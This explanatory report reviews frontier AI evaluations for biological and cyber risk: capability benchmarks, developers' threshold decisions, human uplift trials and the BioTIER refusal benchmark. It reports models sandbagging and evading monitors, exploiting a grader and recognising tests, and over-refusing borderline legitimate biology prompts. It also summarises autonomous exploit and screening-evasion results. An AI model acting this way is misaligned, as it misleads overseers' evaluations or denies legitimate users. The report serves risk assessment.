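In the next group of tests, an AI agent has to complete a task with many steps. ABC-Bench, for example, includes programming the robots that move liquids around a laboratory. The program has to work, so a plausible explanation isn't enough.

In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, another test of this kind, an agent reads a scientific paper about a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool. Its score is measured relative to the original tool's performance, so it can exceed 100%. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task.

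In the previous round, GPT-6 Astra averaged 83% and GPT-5.6 Sol 69% on the same six tasks, a much clearer gap than the one on VCT. But SecureBio had reported an average of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Comparing averages from different reports is therefore a poor way to measure progress, even when the test has the same name.

These results say much less about work at a laboratory bench, where somebody still has to own the robot and load it correctly.

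#### Predicting results that nobody has published

OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold focus on scientific prediction. The company got unpublished measurements from outside scientists and had GPT-6 Astra predict them. The model did not reach the level of concern on any of the four tests.

| What the model predicts | Level of concern | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a virus used in gene therapy will package properly | 0.600 | 0.528 | 0.529 |
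| How changes to the SHP2 protein affect its function | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| How well three bat coronaviruses enter cells through the receptors of 35 mammals | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Which mutations appear as a virus and its bacterial host evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 | – |

The virus-shell result barely changed between the two models, although GPT-6 Astra was far better at hacking. General improvements don't raise every skill equally, which is a good reason to test each domain separately. The levels of concern are given as decimals but are less precise than they look. Although biologists can measure how a protein behaves, nobody has measured how well a model must predict that behaviour to be useful for making a weapon.

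OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of tests for the High and Critical levels, plus others that are informational. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several new tests. One of them, Bio-Probe, uses 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model is given a description of an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. Accurate predictions could let an attacker skip many experiments that would fail.

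Twenty-one results is a small sample. If each gave one yes-or-no question, someone guessing at random would get at least 14 right about 9% of the time. OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a method for predicting something in biology, such as how stable a protein will be. OpenAI grades the accuracy of the predictions separately from the novelty of the method. A standard method can be very accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model invented a new one.

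Another test more closely matches the part of the Critical threshold about a model working without human help. Sequitur Research, an outside group, had GPT-6.2 Astra modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, work that would take weeks in a real one. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance once it started.

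The simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded facility, which fits a state programme better than a terrorist cell. It also included only the failures that its designers had built in. OpenAI doesn't yet have an indicative threshold for this test, so there is no agreed way to interpret even a very good result.

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to get dangerous new ideas out of a railfree GPT-6.2 Astra. They reported "weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is fairly reassuring about the ideas the model produces without being steered. But the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold concerns an expert. A virologist who pushed the model towards a particular idea might get further.

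On SecureBio's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra improved in some areas and declined in others, with no distinct jump in biological ability. OpenAI classified it as High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, an independent commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts that the model belongs at Critical in biology but isn't confident about this.

### How OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra was Critical

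Testers have an advantage in cybersecurity because they can try a real attack on a copy of real software without hurting anyone. OpenAI used both automated tests and work by experts to reach its 1 September finding that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity.

One of the automated tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and tries to exploit the flaw, with credit for partial progress. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even on its lowest effort setting.

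Some of that result may have come from memory. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. The model's score fell to 39.0%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which repeats OpenAI's figures. The fall from 100% doesn't measure how much the model had memorised, because the new score counts only full control of the program, while the old one included partial credit. The newer flaws might also be harder. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol, which got 11.5% on the same flaws, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

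| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known browser flaws into attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | The same, with newer flaws | 39.0% | 11.5% |
| ExploitGym | Turn 869 known flaws into working attacks | 42.4% | 30.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in browser software | 85.4% | 79.1% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code, in one attempt | 88.0% | 55.9% |
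| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 45.5% | 4.5% |

These scores are much higher than the previous model's, but a model could do well on most of the tests and still fall short of the Critical threshold. Reaching it requires finding new flaws in well-defended systems or attacking well-defended targets in a new way. OpenAI's experts therefore tested GPT-6 Astra on a widely used, well-protected browser and the core of a similarly popular and secure operating system. They supplied the goal, the source code and standard tools, and the model could run up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas.

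After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on the browser. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public release, so they had the model adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. The model also found several unknown flaws in the operating system and used one to gain higher privileges, all within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

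Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. On its test of attacks against real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The successes included new flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges.

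OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, but OpenAI has described only two such targets from its own expert tests. Those two plus Irregular's results aren't obviously "many". Still, the model had done the hard part without human ideas, and each result is a lower bound on what it can do. Treating the model as Critical was reasonable, but the decision depended on judgement as well as on the scores.

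OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, then continued smaller work under stricter controls. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that the model was Critical. It said new safety and security requirements were in place by then and that the model's safeguards were good enough for release. This satisfied the promise to halt development only if those requirements amounted to a Critical standard, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

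It released the model on 3 September, with its most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers.

### Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2

Anthropic reached the opposite kind of decision in November, when it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, part of its most capable line of models, had not crossed CB-2. *Claude Mythos 5.2* acknowledges that abilities at this level could help someone create dangerous weapons, and says the company developed its Fable models to make these abilities more widely available.

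The judgement followed two close decisions. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 also fell short, "with some uncertainty". A model below the threshold can therefore still be quite dangerous if a state programme uses it.

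In a November post on Fable and Mythos 5.2, Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. The doubt is reasonable because, although OpenAI could watch its model break into a browser, no responsible company will have a model develop a new weapon to find out whether it can. The evidence for CB-2 has to come from safer tasks and experts' opinions, and either could miss a new ability that doesn't resemble the old ones.

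Anthropic's tests are also slow to repeat. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that the company depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated CB-2 test the review could identify dated from May 2026. Human evaluations are probably better at judging whether a model can replace an expert, but a company can't easily run them on every intermediate version during training, so a model's capabilities could jump between two rounds of testing.

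One proposal is to add warning levels below the top threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues for levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on how much a model reduces particular bottlenecks. In an April 2026 update to its framework announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) added "Tracked Capability Levels" in some domains. Extra levels could let a company start preparing earlier if capabilities improved gradually, but they would help much less if a model skipped them.

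### Why a score can mislead

A test task can be a poor stand-in for the dangerous task it represents. In one OpenAI test, a model designed DNA sequences and another AI program graded them. OpenAI retired the test because a model could raise its score by learning to exploit the grader's mistakes, without designing sequences that worked better in a laboratory.

Another retired test had the model look for working proteins among groups of five candidates. Only one in each group worked. The model wasn't supposed to know this, but some versions inferred it from the name of a setting in the test software. Picking one candidate at random from each group would be right 20% of the time, but GPT-6 Astra scored 0%. This may have more to do with how the model approached the task than with how much biology it knew.

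A stand-in test can also exaggerate the danger. SecureBio tests whether an agent can get past the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders. GPT-6 Astra produced the first answer to earn full marks, but SecureBio's experts had doubts about its efficiency and reliability and weren't sure it would be feasible in practice.

Once two models both score 100% on a test, the test is saturated and can't show that one is much better. OpenAI retired two older hacking tests for this reason before it assessed GPT-6 Astra, and that model has now saturated ExploitBench. A harder replacement can show the differences again, but there are no scores for older models until someone goes back and tests them on it.

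Weak elicitation means failing to draw out what a model can already do, for example by allowing too few attempts. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the problems with one attempt at each and 68.7% with four. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% with one attempt and 99.2% with four. A tester who allowed only one attempt would have underestimated what an attacker could get by trying repeatedly.

More effort may not help if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently, for example by deliberately underperforming, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without being detected in experiments that pushed it to evade the company's monitors, though this doesn't show that it sandbagged on the biology tests. Under its framework, OpenAI can either find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the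 model can do.

GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and did slightly worse on the High-level biology tests. Mowshowitz worries that the model may have been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, though this is mostly a general concern and not a response to these scores. OpenAI still rated the model High despite the small decline. On the Critical-level tests, however, sandbagging could keep a model below the threshold for stronger safeguards.

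## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Capability evaluations mostly test a model by itself, so they don't measure how much a person could do with its help. Researchers measure that directly in uplift trials, in which people attempt the same task with or without AI.

The results so far vary widely. In a biology laboratory, AI models from mid-2025 made no clear difference to how many beginners finished the work. On a practice computer network in 2026, 13 of 20 security testers with AI reached the protected part, compared with 3 of 20 without it.

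### How a trial works and what can distort it

The participants should resemble the attacker in the threat model. In the earlier example, researchers test whether a chatbot helps people repair a bicycle gear. If they recruit professional mechanics, nearly everyone succeeds with or without it, so the measured uplift is close to zero. If they recruit people who have never held a spanner, nearly everyone may fail even with the chatbot, and the measured uplift is again close to zero. The same chatbot could still help keen amateurs a lot.

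Researchers assign people to the groups at random because those who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. For example, they might be better with technology, so they would have done better even without AI. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, but a small trial can still end up with most of the talented people in one group.

Researchers have to block the AI-written answers that search engines now put at the top of the page, or the control group, which is meant to work without AI, will use it as well. They also have to decide whether the AI group gets a model with its safeguards on. A trial with safeguards measures how much help an ordinary user could get, while a trial without them is closer to measuring how much an attacker could get by defeating them.

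Like a capability evaluation, a trial uses a harmless stand-in for the dangerous task. If the stand-in leaves out the step where most attackers fail, the trial can't measure how much AI helps with that step. A trial with a short time limit can also miss benefits that would have appeared later.

The people who score the work shouldn't know who used AI, because they might mark it more generously or more harshly. This bias is easier to avoid when a machine counts living cells than when an expert judges a written plan. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try. Researchers also register their main measure in advance, so they can't pick the most striking of twenty results afterwards.

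The result is a difference between the groups, with a range of uncertainty. With 100 people in each group, a rise from 20% to 50% in successful gear repairs has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 17 to 43 percentage points. With only ten people in each group, the same success rates give an interval of about −10 to 70, so the chatbot might have made people worse at the repairs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label partly because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

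### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work like that involved in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, though about half were studying biological subjects.

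The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

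Participants received training only in safety. They were given a goal for each task but no procedure, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Two coordinators collected and mixed the samples so that the assessors couldn't tell which group each one came from.

The trial had five tasks, all using harmless materials. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

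| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
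| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, which means that chance could plausibly explain each of them.

### What "no significant difference" can show

The main result depends on the nine people who finished, four with AI and five without. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have been ahead.

The interval for the core tasks is also wide compared with the completion rate. At its upper end, AI would have added 6.9 points to a completion rate of 6.6%, roughly doubling it. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, at the low rates they observed, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

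The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect on completion under these conditions. Before the results, subject experts and forecasters with strong track records had predicted completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. That 15-point gain is more than twice the upper bound of the interval. So "no significant difference" here means that mid-2025 AI probably didn't greatly increase what beginners could finish in eight weeks, but it may have helped them somewhat.

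Several other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with AI grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because excluding people who attended less can undo some of the balance that random assignment creates, and because the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the greater chance that one would show a significant difference by luck. In the full group, people with AI finished the cell task about six days earlier on average.

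Hong and colleagues then split the last four tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of these steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the comparison group. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has already passed the first three. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. They ran this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

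The results on individual tasks also complicate the idea that hands-on skill is the main bottleneck for novices. Growing cells depends on tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Assembling the DNA depended heavily on working out which fragments and materials to use, and more than four in five people failed. The chatbots often got the fragments and materials wrong. AI users made their first requests for materials sooner, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate as everyone else.

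AI therefore seems to have helped most with a task that many people could already do, and least with one that nearly everyone failed. Help of this kind adds little to the final success rate, so a newer model that got the DNA sequences right might change the result more than better coaching on working with cells would.

### Biology on a computer and on paper

AI helped novices much more when the work was entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* compared 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI got about 17% right, compared with about 5% for those with only the internet, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

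On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so this doesn't show that novices with AI are as capable as virologists.

AI made a clear difference on every set of problems except one, a long exercise in designing a virus experiment. This may be because the researchers had given the human participants the key scientific paper, so even the control group didn't need help finding it. However, the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions for that exercise, so the result is weak evidence either way.

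The study was less strict than the laboratory trial. Only ten people answered the written questions, switching between working with and without AI, and a few participants found some of the questions online. These problems could change the exact figure, but the gap is probably too large for them to explain all of it.

Developers have also run trials in which people write a plan that nobody carries out. In one Anthropic trial, groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some contractors had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups this small can reveal a very large effect but don't measure a modest one reliably.

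In a newer Anthropic trial, people tried to write virology procedures, but nobody produced a complete one. Those using Claude Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 mistakes that graders considered critical, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report. Another summary, titled *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives an average of 11.6 for people with only the internet.

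Cutting the number of critical mistakes by more than half is substantial help, but a plan with four of them may be just as certain to fail as a plan with eleven. An attacker's success would depend on whether they could find and fix the last few. The comparison between models is also noisy. People using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than those using its successor, which seems more likely to reflect differences between the groups of people than a decline in the newer model.

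Two earlier studies, which assessed written work, are now mostly of historical interest. In 2024, RAND had teams plan a biological attack with or without a chatbot and found no significant difference in how workable their plans were. OpenAI asked experts and students questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, and those with GPT-4 did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

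### Trials in cybersecurity

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 157 people, run for the UK's AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds. They attempted three practice attacks, each made up of a series of challenges. Half of the participants had access to leading models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

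As with the core laboratory tasks, almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", meaning that the model gave people some basic skills, or simply enough encouragement to keep going. This finding doesn't fit well with the claim that the most serious help comes at one hard step. Onboarding might increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases each attempt's chance of success.

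Unlike the laboratory trial, this one left the models' safeguards on. Half of the people with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people needed three or more follow-ups. The measured effect may therefore be smaller than it would have been without safeguards.

The results became outdated unusually quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands and write programs by itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, whereas human participants had been given eight hours. The person supervising it gave it simple instructions, used no real hacking knowledge, and mainly dealt with programs that had stopped responding.

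This follow-up had no control group and tested an agent more than a person, so it isn't an uplift trial. It still changes how to interpret the original trial when assessing today's risk. Even before RAND published that trial's results in May, a novice who could install the right software could solve challenges that nearly everyone using a 2025 chatbot had failed. Neither study included defenders who could notice the attack and respond.

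In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied penetration testers, who break into networks with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 participants by experience and randomly gave one member of each pair Claude Code running the DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash model. Each person then had eight hours to find as many weaknesses as possible in a practice network.

The testers with AI found an average of 15.3 weaknesses, compared with 5.6 for those without, and had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. All 40 people got into the outer part of the network, but only 13 of the 20 with AI and 3 of the 20 without it found a weakness inside the protected part. In a single run without a human partner, the same AI found 22 weaknesses but did not get into the protected part.

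Of the human trials, this one most clearly supports the idea that help matters most where people would otherwise fail. Counting weaknesses alone would not have shown this, because the AI working by itself found more than the average human-AI pair. The AI also made people less careful about limits. Fifteen of the 20 testers who used it tried something outside the area they had permission to attack, compared with two of the others.

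AI did not help everyone equally, and the best single score came from someone working without it. Aguirre and colleagues saw larger gains among novices, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biology evidence, suggests that people with some university training may gain more because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. Both could be right, since skilled people have little to gain on easy tasks they can already do, and novices may fail at hard tasks even with help.

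| Trial | Who took part | AI | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 laboratory novices | Leading models of mid-2025 | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% finished the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI; not significant |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 biology novices | Several models of 2025 | Biology problems on a computer | About 17% correct, against 5% |
| Anthropic | People with the model or only the internet | Claude Mythos Preview | Written virology procedures | 4.3 critical mistakes, against 11.6 |
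| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical users | Leading models of 2025 | Three practice cyberattacks | Mostly not significant; 18 points for novices on the easiest |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 penetration testers | Claude Code with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Open-ended test of a practice network | 65% got inside, against 15% |

### Why benchmark scores and trial results differ

One interpretation of the laboratory trial is that high benchmark scores don't translate into practical help in the lab. The models were chosen because they scored high on biology tests, in some cases higher than experts. Yet participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold and move things. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it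 would have helped.

Part of the gap appears before any lab work begins. On one molecular biology test in the computer-based study, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, but novices using AI scored 25.3%. The novices scored about half as well because they asked poor questions, chose the wrong answer or trusted their own judgement over a better answer from the AI. Benchmarks don't measure these losses because the question goes directly to the model.

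The trials may instead underestimate how much AI can help an attacker today. The models in the laboratory trial are now well over a year old, and participants had little practice with them. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model identify what went wrong. Participants also weren't allowed to study at home, whereas a determined attacker could spend months learning to use a model well.

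More practice might not have helped much, though, since people who used the models more heavily were not significantly more successful at growing cells. This is weak evidence, because people choose how much to use a chatbot and those who are struggling may use it most. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. Participants had a ready-made laboratory and a list of available materials that included the right ones, and they didn't have to hide.

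People who favour the second reading also argue that small gains add up, but an average gain can't simply be multiplied across steps. Participants who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others, and a step that most people already pass has little room to improve. If AI made each of three steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, multiplying would make the whole sequence about 2.7 times as likely to succeed. The statistical model that produced the 1.4 figure put the gain for the three core tasks together at only about 1.3 times, and that estimate was uncertain.

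Even a large gain in laboratory performance wouldn't raise the danger by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. An attacker would still have to want to cause harm, obtain the materials and complete the other stages.

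The first reading is better supported for beginners using the chatbots of mid-2025, but it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. In cybersecurity, a nearly impossible set of challenges became easy within a few months, mainly because an agent could do the work itself. Biology may change more slowly because someone or something still has to handle the cells. But the September 2026 review still relied on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence about novices in the laboratory.

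### Cost, delay and ethics

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to one of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026). That is comparable to the cost of building a good biology benchmark, which can be between about $0.4 million and $2.9 million. The trial took a team of four more than a year, and staff were harder to find than money. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model for participants to use is fairly cheap.

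A bigger problem is that these trials are slow. Companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were in the laboratory, and another six months passed between the last session and publication. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimates that AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months, so the models a trial tested can be outdated by the time its results are published.

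METR proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using benchmarks to check the models released in between. If a trial found more uplift than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. Companies also need to build their safeguards before a trial gives a worrying result, since good safeguards take months to develop.

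Anthropic doesn't run human trials for every release. In its July 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 5, it based the biological results on automated evaluations. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* later urged the company to expand its human-run evaluations and work with outside groups on new ones.

Marshall and colleagues call uplift studies "expensive, slow, and ethically constrained". Even a trial that uses harmless materials teaches laboratory skills that people could misuse, and a detailed report could reveal where AI helps an attacker most. Hong and colleagues got an ethics board's approval for their trial and asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts whether they could safely publish it. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body that helped fund the trial, had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders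 had no authority over the trial's design.

Trials with experts would be even harder than trials with novices. A novice trial can use an established procedure and check whether people complete it. To test whether AI helps experts invent a new threat, researchers would have to recruit scarce specialists for both groups and give them a harmless, unsolved problem. They would then have to grade the work without a known answer.

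## Separating dangerous from legitimate requests

Once a developer knows where its model could help an attacker, it has to withhold that help without refusing everyone else who asks about the same subject. Doctors, students and vaccine researchers ask about viruses every day, and almost none of them want to hurt anyone. Developers therefore try to find the small part of the science they need to restrict.

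### Why broad filters block so many people

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot receives a million biology requests and 10 of them are dangerous. The developer can choose between a broad filter that blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 5% of the legitimate ones, and a narrow filter that blocks 95% of the dangerous requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones.

| Per million requests | Broad filter | Narrow filter |
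|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests blocked, out of 10 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | About 50,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are dangerous | About 1 in 5,000 | About 1 in 100 |

The fractions are averages. Over ten million requests, the broad filter would miss one dangerous request and the narrow filter would miss five.

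A 5% false-alarm rate blocks many legitimate requests because it applies to almost a million of them. The broad filter blocks more than 120,000 extra legitimate requests for each extra dangerous one it catches. A developer might accept that trade-off if the dangerous request would otherwise lead to a pandemic. But an attacker who gets one answer usually has many other steps to complete, so most missed requests would probably cause no harm.

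Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent chance of getting through, someone who tried 14 times would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against the broad filter and 51% of the time against the narrow one. That favours the broad filter, unless the developer also watches for repeated attempts. A virologist who asked 260 harmless questions would set off the broad filter about 13 times and look much like the attacker. With the narrow filter, the virologist would probably never be blocked, so an account with 13 blocked requests would stand out.

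The narrow filter looks better for most purposes, but nobody can build it without first working out which part of biology is dangerous.

### Sorting biology into three tiers

SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark, published in July 2026, is an attempt to separate dangerous from legitimate biology requests. Marshall and colleagues divide biology into three tiers and recommend who should get answers in each.

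| Tier | What it covers | Who should get answers | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | A very small set of topics that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as getting hold of dangerous pathogens | Nobody, except specially vetted people who test safeguards | 249 |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | Research methods with legitimate uses and notable potential for misuse, such as general virus engineering | Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work | 149 |
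| Related Biology | Ordinary biology, plus harmless questions about risky subjects | Everyone | 144 |

The top tier has the most prompts even though it covers the smallest part of biology. Marshall and colleagues also want developers to remove that tier's contents from training data.

The middle tier is the main difference from a simple list of banned topics, because it lets a developer give some information only to verified scientists. Vaccine researchers need to know how to modify viruses, but someone who wants to make a virus more dangerous might need the same information. With only two tiers, a developer would have to give it to everyone or to no one. A separate label marks prompts about pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, so a developer can keep restricting those even for verified scientists.

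Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the 542 prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of expert review. The specialists varied the length, tone and level of detail, and left the organism's name out of some dangerous prompts, so that a model couldn't do well just by reacting to alarming words. Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 are close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. One is about how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection, which a nursing student might want to know.

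The harmless prompts are generally shorter and more conceptual than the dangerous ones, so a model could score fairly well by declining practical requests about biology, even if it did not detect the danger.

### How 52 models did

Marshall and colleagues gave each of 52 models every prompt ten times. They treated the user as an anonymous member of the public, so refusal was the correct response to all 398 prompts in the upper two tiers. The rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

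Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused more harmless prompts than any other model. It answered only 76.3% of them, while most of the 52 models answered more than 98%. The harmless prompts it refused were mostly close to the boundary with harmful ones, so its safeguards seem to be slightly too broad. Several other Claude models refused more than 90% of the prompts they should refuse and still answered at least 86% of the harmless ones.

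Anthropic protected some of its models less than others. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused only 41.1% of the prompts in the upper tiers. This is reasonable if a weaker model can't give an attacker much uplift, but safety teams have to check that for the particular steps where attackers fail.

Almost every model did poorly on one theme in the top tier, which Marshall and colleagues did not name for safety reasons. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt in it, and it accounted for 42% to 45% of the prompts that each of the four most cautious models wrongly answered. The developers may all have overlooked the same topic, or they may consider it less dangerous than SecureBio does. An attacker held back by a problem within that theme might get an answer from the most cautious model almost as easily as from the least cautious one, and the average score of 96.4% would not show this.

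BioTIER records whether a model gave the substance that the user asked for, but not whether the answer was correct, complete or usable. A model that confidently described an unworkable procedure would get the same mark as one that described a working procedure. DeepSeek-V3.1's 5.6% therefore shows that it was willing to answer, but not how much its answers would help an attacker.

The scores could also make cautious models look safer than they are. Each test was a single message in English, with no attempt to trick the model. Someone who spread a request over a long conversation might get more help from the same model.

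### Scores that change after release

Marshall and colleagues retested four leading models on 2 July, only weeks after the first test. Three models' scores on prompts they should refuse had shifted by 12 to 28 percentage points. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and xAI's Grok 4.20 fell from 80.2% to 68.0%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed at about 95%.

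In the first test, all of Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals came from the model itself. In July, almost all of them came from a filter outside the model, so Google had probably added a filter or made one stricter. The share of harmless prompts that Gemini answered hardly changed. This is good evidence that a developer can refuse many more dangerous requests without blocking many more legitimate ones, at least when it starts from a fairly permissive model.

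These shifts led SecureBio to repeat the test regularly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports the first results, from October and early November. Between 29 October and 5 November, the share of harmless prompts that Claude Opus 5.5 answered rose from 37.3% to 56.7%, while it continued to refuse about 99% of the prompts it should refuse. The share of dangerous prompts that Grok 4.7 refused fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80%. Both changes came from filters outside the models. Results for most other models were steady.

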